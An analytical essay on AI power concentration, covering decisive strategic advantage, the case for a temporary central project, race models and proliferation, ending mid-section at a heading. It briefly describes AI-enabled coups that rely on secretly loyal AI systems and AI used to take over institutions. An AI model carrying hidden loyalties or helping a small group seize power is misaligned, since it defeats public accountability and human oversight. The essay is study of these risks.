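# Concentration of power in one AI developer or state during the transition to advanced AI

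## The question and the argument step by step

During the transition to advanced AI, one company, government or alliance could come to control the most capable AI systems and, through them, a large share of the world's economic and military power. Many writers on AI consider this a danger. Others argue that very capable AI is too dangerous to leave to competing projects, so one actor should take charge until the danger has passed and share power afterwards. The dispute is about systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make some of the most capable models in existence and are the closest to building either.

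Suppose one such project is a few weeks from superintelligence and its nearest rival is six months behind. The project can keep control by running the system itself and using it to stop anyone else from building an equally capable one, but the rest of the world then depends on the good behaviour of one board of directors. It can share the system, for instance by publishing the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model), but that also gives the system to people who want to build biological weapons. Or it can stop, in which case the rival probably reaches the same point six months later.

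Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from an institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains how a project could face this choice alone. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what written constitution to train it to follow. The obvious arrangement is to let the project's governing board decide whenever the constitution is unclear or needs changing, which gives the board control of the AGI and of the systems the AGI goes on to build. If AI systems then take over AI research, this may cause an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress that ends in superintelligence. Forethought thinks that a project in this position might quickly automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise its own army and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. The project might then give power back, but only if it chose to. Forethought calls all this speculative.

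Developers already discuss the choice in roughly these terms. In October 2026 The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described three proposals to his staff. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, the first is an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second would merge the main laboratories, or pool their research, in one international consortium. In the third, a developer whose AI has learned to improve itself uses its new economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Altman favoured the inspectorate and called the third path "terrible". A fuller account in Chinese, 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, adds that OpenAI has to decide within a year which path to promote, and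 that Altman thinks it cannot give ground to competitors meanwhile. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with what he has published. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) prefers power spread among people to power held by a few companies. He also expects periods when OpenAI must solve safety problems with governments and other developers before it goes further.

### Three kinds of central project, two kinds of concentration

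A central project is a company, state or coalition that alone develops or controls the most advanced AI. A company is subject to a government that has far more force and can monitor the company and seize it if it looks too powerful. Forethought therefore rates a private company as the least likely of the three to become a de facto world government. A state has no government above it, but other states can bargain for a copy of the model weights by threatening war or withholding parts that chip factories need. A coalition of states is harder to threaten because it has more force than a single state, may contain the whole chip supply chain and has fewer potential adversaries.

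Power can concentrate in two separate ways: outwards, when one project outgrows all others, and inwards, when a few people take over that project. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes an invented scenario in which both happen. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and the US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into one project under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 power has concentrated outwards, as the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. It has also concentrated inwards, because executives at Apex and one other firm steer the council through AI systems that draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options, and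 so have no need to seize the council outright, though they could.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on inward capture. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of human supporters. One route the paper examines is secret loyalty, where an AI system is secretly disposed to serve a particular person or group.

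The distinction matters in practice because a measure that reduces one kind of risk can increase the other. Merging rival laboratories ends the race between them but creates a single organization worth capturing. According to 80,000 Hours, closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to grab power but may make it easier for the officials in charge of oversight to do so.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that probability comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that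 involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so they are best read as one informed person's ranking of the routes.

### The sequencing claim

The sequencing claim is that strong central authority must come first and liberalisation can follow once the danger has passed. Liberalisation here means spreading power to more people and restoring rights, competition and the ability to remove rulers.

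The case for central authority is older than today's AI industry. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name "singleton" to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The term covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another.

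What all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom lists four that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve:

- arms races with weapons that could cause extinction
- a race to colonise space that burns up resources common to all
- extreme inequality, after one state or group gains a decisive technology and uses it against the rest
- evolutionary pressures that push a population somewhere terrible

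The inequality item is hard to reconcile with letting one AI project win. Bostrom's remedy for a winner who takes everything is a singleton that exists *before* anyone has won and could therefore divide the gains more fairly.

Bostrom does not promise a handover, in which a temporary central authority gives up its exceptional power. He thought that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". The second half of the sequencing claim came from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They argue that because no competent worldwide body is steering the arrival of AGI, whoever is in front has to prevent a catastrophe, perhaps through one drastic intervention known as a pivotal act. In their view, that group should remove the immediate danger, put off every lasting decision while time is short, and leave the choice of what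 the future looks like to some healthy process that allows for moral growth, rather than make it themselves. The last step is meant to avoid lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse. If the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, they would have made slavery permanent too, and nobody has good reason to think that the present generation has nothing left to learn about morality.

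The main reason to expect the second stage to go well is that the deadline would be gone. With nobody about to destroy the world, humanity could spend decades on the question, and scientists have a good record on hard problems when they have time. Forethought suggests an explicitly interim arrangement whose members bind themselves to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. It recommends this only as a precaution in case the first AGI project does turn into a world government, and does not argue that the arrangement is best all things considered. Political scientists have long disputed a similar sequence for ordinary countries, in which a strong state comes first and democracy later.

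### The five premises

Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. One actor can gain a decisive lead. The usual term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals combined. Nobody has one today. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all been within a few months of one another in capability. The lead would therefore have to come out of an intelligence explosion, and only some intelligence explosions would do. Progress would have to be fast, it would have to last, and the project would have to manage it without depending on outsiders. Rivals would also have to fail to start explosions of their own in time, to steal the weights or to extort a share by threats. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but about an extreme one it says only that present evidence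 cannot rule it out.

2. Using that lead would lower the danger more than rivalry would. A sole developer has no competitor to tempt it into skimping on safety, and 80,000 Hours grants that sole control could also reduce the risk of great-power war and of catastrophic misuse. But the premise has to count the road as well as the destination. If everyone expects the winner to take all, the stakes of the race rise, and those who are losing have more reason to gamble. The comparison also has to include more than a free-for-all, since regulation, treaties and better safety techniques might control the same risks with several developers still in business. OpenAI rejects the premise outright, in a statement of its commitments: "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". That is a declaration of belief by a company that earns its living by distributing AI, and it settles little.

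3. The holder would control its own AI and act with restraint. Two conditions hide in this sentence. The technical one is that the AI does what the holder intends and conceals no loyalty to anyone else. The human one is that the people giving the orders use their power for the stated purpose and nothing further. Success on the technical side does not help with the human side and can make it worse, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence is exactly what a tyrant would want. 80,000 Hours points out that leaders whose position is secure would pay no price for dropping other people's interests whenever these became inconvenient.

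4. The holder would give power back. For this there has to be a point at which the danger is over, someone who can recognise that point (preferably someone other than the holder), and a recipient fit to take over. The holder also has to go through with it. Here the argument meets a commitment problem: a promise fails to persuade because the one who makes it will later gain by breaking it. The form of the handover is a difficulty too. Forethought mentions publishing the models or giving the weights to political leaders. If dangerous models in many hands were the original reason for central control, then publishing them brings the danger back unless strong defences exist by that time, while giving them to political leaders may only change who holds the monopoly.

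5. Somebody could still correct the mistakes made in the meantime. In a world of many states, Bostrom notes, a state that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors, its people can emigrate, other states can intervene, and happier societies next door give reformers something to copy. None of this works against a bad singleton. A good one might keep a variety of different societies alive inside itself as a safeguard, but it would have to want to. 80,000 Hours adds that strikes and uprisings lose their bite once machines do the work and the fighting, and that a government run by AI could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death.

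The conclusion depends on all five premises. Without a decisive lead, no actor can carry out the plan, and if a lead would not make the world safer, there is no reason to want one. If the holder lacks control or restraint, the result is the catastrophe the plan was meant to prevent. Without the handover, the plan is a proposal for permanent rule. Some people might defend that, but it is a different argument. And if nobody can correct mistakes, a bad decision in the first year may persist however good the holder's intentions are.

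Someone who is 80 percent confident of each premise, given that the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of all five at 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, the chance is about 59 percent. Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that the later numbers should be higher than the earlier ones. They argue that people who have aligned a superintelligence and ended the danger have shown rare competence and sanity, and so are more likely than most to see why they should not rule. 80,000 Hours allows for such a selection effect but does not find it compelling, and suspects that people willing to seize power tend to have other bad traits.

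A worse problem is that the first and last premises are in tension, whatever percentages we choose. A larger lead makes its holder more able to suppress a dangerous rival, but it also leaves outsiders less able to correct the holder's errors. A lead just large enough to stop other AI projects and too small to resist correction would satisfy both premises, but nothing about how an intelligence explosion works would keep the lead at that size.

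Still, a product of 33 percent does not refute the claim, because it has to be compared with the odds of the alternatives. Someone who thinks an open race almost certainly ends in human extinction would accept a one-in-three chance, whereas someone who thinks ordinary regulation will probably be enough would not. The possible failures also differ in severity. If no decisive lead ever appears, the world may be roughly where it was, but if the holder never gives power back, the loss may be permanent.

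### Two weaker claims

Two other claims often travel with the sequencing claim and lend it a plausibility that it has not earned.

One claim is that the world needs some central enforcement. Arms races are Bostrom's leading example, and it is hard to see how rival developers could keep to a safety limit if nobody checked. But a body that inspects and punishes does not have to build AI, let alone be the only one that does. Altman's preferred path, the inspectorate, is such a body. It leaves several developers at work and gives none of them a decisive lead, so a person can support it and reject all five premises. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers both a sole holder of superintelligence and an enforcer, which may be so slight that most inhabitants never notice it. Arguments for an enforcer like that do not justify giving one company or government sole possession of superintelligence.

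The other claim is that concentration is inevitable. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this more likely than not, which is well short of certain, and gave no date. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international institutions. He also thought technologies such as surveillance might extend the trend, though cryptography could work against it. Over the shorter period that matters for AI, 80,000 Hours lists several ways power might stay spread out: AI may speed up AI research only weakly, so laggards catch up; existing institutions may respond in time; and would-be usurpers may not trust their own AI systems enough to try. Even nonplus, who assumes away both of the big technical uncertainties, gives about a 77 percent chance that no group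 of fewer than 25 people ends up in control.

Even if a singleton were inevitable, the sequencing claim would not follow. Someone who is sure that a singleton will form one day can still want it to form late, by treaty among many states, without a period in which a single project has unchecked power over the rest of the world.

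## How one developer or state could gain a decisive lead

Developers measure their leads in months, but a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage in capability when the technology is improving faster. If a rival is L months behind on the same curve and capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). A rival four months behind is therefore behind by a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and by a factor of 16 if it doubles every month.

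"Capability" here has to mean something that can meaningfully double, such as how much useful research a project's AI systems can do in a day.

### How the gap opens and what would close it

The factor of 16 takes four months to appear. Suppose both developers double their capability every four months and the leader is four months ahead, so its capability is twice its rival's. The leader then finds a way to double every month, which the rival will also find four months later. The ratio between them rises to 3.4 after one month, 5.7 after two, 9.5 after three and 16 after four. It stays at 16 once the rival speeds up too, and the leader would have to accelerate again to widen it.

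*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, one of which it calls the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect that once AI does the research, progress will compound exponentially and any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time". Under plain exponential growth, the absolute gap would grow, but the ratio between the leader and the rest would stay constant. For the ratio to keep growing, the growth rate itself would have to keep rising, which is a much stronger assumption.

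The calculation also assumes that nothing leaks, that nothing runs out, and that capability turns into power.

If a rival's spies copy the leader's model weights when the weights are a month old, the rival's disadvantage falls from a factor of 16 to a factor of 2, provided it has the chips to run the model. But a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power will probably fall behind again after a single theft.

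If the leader runs short of something such as chips, data or good ideas and stalls after two months of fast progress, the ratio peaks at 5.7. The rival reaches its own fast stretch in month four, when the ratio is down to 4, and draws level in month six. The leader would therefore have to do something decisive with its advantage within those six months.

The link from capability to power is the hardest to quantify. If power grew only with the square root of capability, a 16-fold lead in capability would give a 4-fold lead in power. Faster research does not by itself speed up factories, flight tests or troop training. But some military technologies have thresholds, near which a modest technical edge could be decisive. For example, improving a missile defence from stopping nine in ten warheads to stopping all of them would remove the enemy's nuclear deterrent.

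### The argument for a de facto world government

Forethought argues that a project whose board controls the first AGI could become a world government without intending to. Unless others quickly constrained it, the project could use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence, and could claim the resources of space before others got there.

According to Forethought, the likelihood of a decisive lead depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed is the doubling time in the calculation above. Duration determines whether the leader pulls far ahead or stalls while the rival catches up. Concentration matters because a project that relies on others for chips, data or engineers can lose its lead if they stop cooperating or start helping a competitor.

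The case for expecting fast progress is that AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, and improvements after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three. The combined effect is equivalent to training computation growing more than 30-fold a year. While AI does a small share of research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI effort rivals human effort, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate. However, these rates describe only one input, research effort, and are weak evidence of how many discoveries it will produce.

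Amadori and colleagues list several ways superintelligence could lead to military supremacy, including missile defences that undermine mutual deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated swarms of drones, and automated industry to mass-produce all of this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* they quote repeatedly, thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of months could be decisive, even against a nuclear power. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for a ban on the spread of the technology. None of these weapons exists in the form the argument requires, so the claim that they would beat a nuclear state is an extrapolation from what faster research might produce.

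A company is less likely than a state to end up in this position, because its own government can seize it once its power becomes obvious. Forethought expects that the government would step in, resulting in a hastily assembled state project. This reasoning holds if the government notices in time. In the example above, the ratio rose from 2 to 16 in four months, which leaves a government little time to discover what is happening in a data centre, agree on what it means and intervene.

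### How concentrated the frontier is now

By public measures, nobody has anything close to a decisive lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

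The race was still close in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI and three points behind it on Artificial Analysis, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon one point further back.

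These rankings mostly cover released models, and a developer could be further ahead in private. In one case, though, an unreleased model gave its developer little advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged it nearly as good as Mythos at cyberattacks.

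All three companies are American, so the figures that show competition between firms also show concentration in one country. The trailing group is mostly Chinese. Epoch AI scored Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 153.2 in May 2026, about what Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the frontier. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, in the newsletter Transformer, estimates the American lead at about seven months.

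Epoch AI found that since January 2026, models with openly published weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It is larger in hacking, at six to seven months according to the October figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The real gap may be wider because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private tests can also be biased if the testers run open models through inferior hosting services.

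Here is what the calculation makes of gaps of this size.

| Lead | Capability doubles every 4 months | every 2 months | every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median stay at the top of the ECI) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 months (closed over open models) | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months (an estimate for the US over China) | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

If progress continues at one doubling every four months, none of these leads looks large enough for world domination. If it speeds up to one doubling a month, even a seven-week lead is a substantial advantage, and a seven-month lead might be enough for anything, including world domination.

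Computing power is much less evenly spread than model quality. Transformer estimates that the United States has about ten times as much of it as China. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's chief executive said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could give him only 16,000. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 that year for all of China's AI companies. He thought the shortage would last at least three years. OpenAI planned to use about eight times DeepSeek's total effective computing power just to run its automated research assistant.

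A tenfold advantage in chips now yields a lead of only some months, which suggests that followers can get a long way by copying ideas and using their chips more efficiently. The same advantage could produce a much larger lead if AI systems begin to do most of the research, because the country with ten times the chips would then have the equivalent of something like ten times the research staff.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

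The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on whether the doubling time is about to fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out a test for whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no increase in outside inputs such as human researchers and training chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research, which produces better algorithms. If an initial improvement leads to a larger one through this loop, progress accelerates without added inputs, but if it leads to a smaller one, progress slows unless developers keep adding people and chips.

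The strength of the loop is a product of three numbers, and it has to exceed 1:

- The return to research is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, on a scale derived from the ECI.
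- The response of research effort to more capable AI is the number that nobody has measured properly.

With the first two fixed, the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point has to make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

To estimate how close the industry is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Measured benefits to engineers were around zero at first, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes the strength of the loop roughly 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

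The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. It uses the engineers' own estimate without adjustment, and engineering is only part of research, which also needs chips and experiments. The figure could be too low for today, because it is an average over more than a year and the benefit of each additional point has been rising. According to the paper, the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could become so in the near future.

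At the same estimated 9 percent per point, today's 8-point gap between closed and open models would make a laboratory's researchers roughly twice as productive with the closed model as with the open one (1.09⁸ ≈ 2). That is a real advantage, but probably not enough to let a developer or state disarm a great power.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's coding agents complete an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Results vary widely by type of work, with the agents completing 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25 percent in writing the code that serves finished models to users. Researchers said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of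 its staff, to keep the agents for three months.

Most of the important ideas still come from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, some researchers on the main training run for GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

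OpenAI grants that part of the improvement in success rates may come from changes in which tasks people hand over. More activity also need not mean faster science, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions. Agent working time per researcher grew elevenfold within months. Over a longer period, from August 2025, frontier models gained 16.4 ECI points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the index, against Epoch's figure of 14 a year since late 2024, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). So a huge increase in automated labour has so far coincided with, at most, a slight increase in the pace of progress, and growth in computing power over the same period may explain even that. The agents' work could still affect later models.

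A steady trend in AI progress would not rule out self-amplification. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement as a feedback loop opposed by the growing difficulty of research. In that model, a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, so a government that waits for acceleration might act too late. Rapid progress can also happen without self-amplification.

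### Copying, bottlenecks and sabotage

Critics who doubt that one developer or state could gain a decisive lead have good evidence, including how quickly AI spreads. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on a better model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. They also think Kimi's maker obtained advanced Nvidia chips by smuggling or by renting them in Thailand.

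Ideas also spread between developers. *Recursive Criticality* models several developers and finds that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single developer is. The resulting intelligence explosion would have no single owner, so it could meet Forethought's criterion for speed but not its criterion for concentration.

Still, how far a leader's advances spread depends partly on its own choices. Outsiders cannot distil a model they have no access to, and a company whose internal systems are improving quickly has strong reasons to stop releasing them and stop publishing its research. The releases and publications that help rivals keep up today might therefore end when they matter most. A rival could still steal the leader's work, but it would need the chips to use it.

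*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop does not by itself imply runaway growth, because energy, hardware, the rate of experiments and diminishing returns can all hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A million brilliant AI researchers would still have to share the same chips to run their experiments. Gains from improving a single component can also be limited, since software that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI expects that hard-to-automate tasks could take up a growing share of its researchers' time and hold back the rest of their work.

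AI might also advance quickly in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software, and slowly in fields where answers are harder to check. A developer with this kind of lead could produce major mathematical results without having an army, but it could still do harm because software skills include hacking.

Physical limits make a sudden explosion in AI capabilities less likely, but they do not clearly favour an even spread of power. There is evidence that recent improvements in algorithms have helped most at very large scale. If so, a better algorithm is more useful to whoever has the most chips, and a shortage of computing power slows everyone down without changing their order. The leader may even extend its lead by selling AI and buying more chips with the proceeds. This takes years because it requires building data centres, and local opposition stopped at least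 20 such projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Rivals may try to stop a project before it gains a decisive lead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), accept that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They argue that other states would therefore threaten to sabotage a project that came close, and that the threat could deter the attempt. Forethought expects the prospect of a world government to push excluded countries towards stealing weights, cutting corners on safety or bombing the project. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal is partly meant to prevent last-ditch sabotage, so he too accepts that China could try it.

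For the threat to work, a rival has to know how far along the leader is, be able to do serious damage, and act while it still can. Going by the earlier example, the useful period might be the month or two when the ratio is between 3 and 6. Before that there is little to detect, and afterwards the leader's defences may be too good. Sabotage also has limited effect, because wrecking a data centre sets the leader back by months but leaves its knowledge intact. An attack on the territory of a nuclear power could start a war over a mistaken estimate of research productivity. The deterrent would be more stable if everyone could see the relevant numbers. OpenAI wants the law to require every laboratory to publish its indicators of self-improvement, mainly for the sake of public oversight, but a foreign government could use the same figures to work out how much time it has left to act.

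## Whether one project would be safer than several

A decisive lead is worth having only if it makes the world safer. People who want fewer AI projects give two reasons to think it would: rivals may skimp on safety to finish first, and each extra project is one more place from which a dangerous system could escape or be stolen. Both reasons have some merit, but merging projects also changes how the remaining ones behave.

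### How racing lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

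A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all teams have the same safety level s. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team gains e if the success is its own. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain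 equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability, a team of capability x chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead therefore makes the leader more cautious, which is the main attraction of concentrating development.

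Here are the chances of disaster for a few values.

| What teams know | μ = 1, e = 1: 2 teams | 5 teams | μ = 1, e = 0.5: 2 teams | 5 teams | μ = 2, e = 1: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

In all these cases, going from two teams to five makes disaster more likely, and halving enmity makes it less likely. More surprisingly, disaster is least likely when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so do two teams that know they are closely matched. This counts against OpenAI's proposal that every laboratory publish its indicators of self-improvement. However, the table also shows that if enmity is low, making everything public can be safer than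 letting each team know only its own capability.

Adding teams can even reduce the risk. With e = 0.5, μ = 5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and it is unlikely that all five are weak.

In the model, a single team has no rival to beat, so it would choose total safety and run no risk. This result depends on the assumption that haste is the only cause of disaster. A real monopolist could also build a dangerous system through ignorance or overconfidence.

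Mergers might also raise enmity. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends on the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) only through the product en. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and two superpowers with an enmity of 1 both have en = 2, and at μ = 1 both face a 50 percent chance of disaster. Merging the companies into national projects would then leave the risk unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, but also building trust and sharing technology, and a merger meant to defeat a foreign rival would probably hinder both.

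### How more projects multiply the risk

The other argument for fewer projects is about proliferation. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can un-invent it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Bostrom thinks cities would have become uninhabitable even in an optimistic scenario.

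Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no world authority can reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly hurt them. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

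He distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, and a single AI project would help with only some of them. It could keep a dangerous capability away from individuals who want to kill millions. If it had no rivals, it would also remove the temptation to strike first. But it would not help with a technology that even well-coordinated developers would go ahead with because they misjudged the risk.

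Bostrom's general remedy is extremely effective policing together with strong global governance. As an example of what such policing might involve, he describes a world in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors in real time. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He argues that it may be too late to build such a system once the danger is visible. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could serve as the global authority if it could impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency. But Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

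The worry about proliferation is that each additional project adds another chance of catastrophe. If n projects each have an independent probability p of causing one, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 5 percent, this is 5 percent for one project and about 23 percent for five. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and different assumptions would change the result substantially.

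| Projects | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One at 5% | 5% |
| Five at 5%, independent | 23% |
| Five at 5%, with a 2.5% chance that a shared flaw ruins all of them | 14% |
| Five at 5%, all failing together or not at all | 5% |
| Five at 2%, independent | 10% |
| Five at 1%, independent | 5% |
| Two at 5%, independent | 10% |
| Two at 12%, independent | 23% |

Developers use similar methods, so their projects may fail in similar ways. If five projects all rely on the same training technique and it has a hidden flaw, closing four of them would remove little of the danger.

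Regulation could reduce risk as much as merging five projects into one, but it would have to cut the risk per project by about four-fifths. Five projects that each carry a 1 percent risk are together about as safe as one that carries a 5 percent risk.

Suppose there are four Western projects and one Chinese project, each with a 5 percent risk. If the Western projects merge into one national project and nothing else changes, the total risk falls from 23 to 10 percent. But if the merger intensifies the international race and raises the risk to 12 percent for each of the two remaining projects, the total is back at 23 percent.

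The formula is a stronger argument against giving everyone access to dangerous systems than against having five laboratories. If one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, giving a million people access creates a 63 percent chance that somebody uses it, and giving ten million people access makes its use almost certain. Five laboratories that all keep such a weapon from the public avoid this problem about as well as one does, if their security is equally good.

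### One Western project or several

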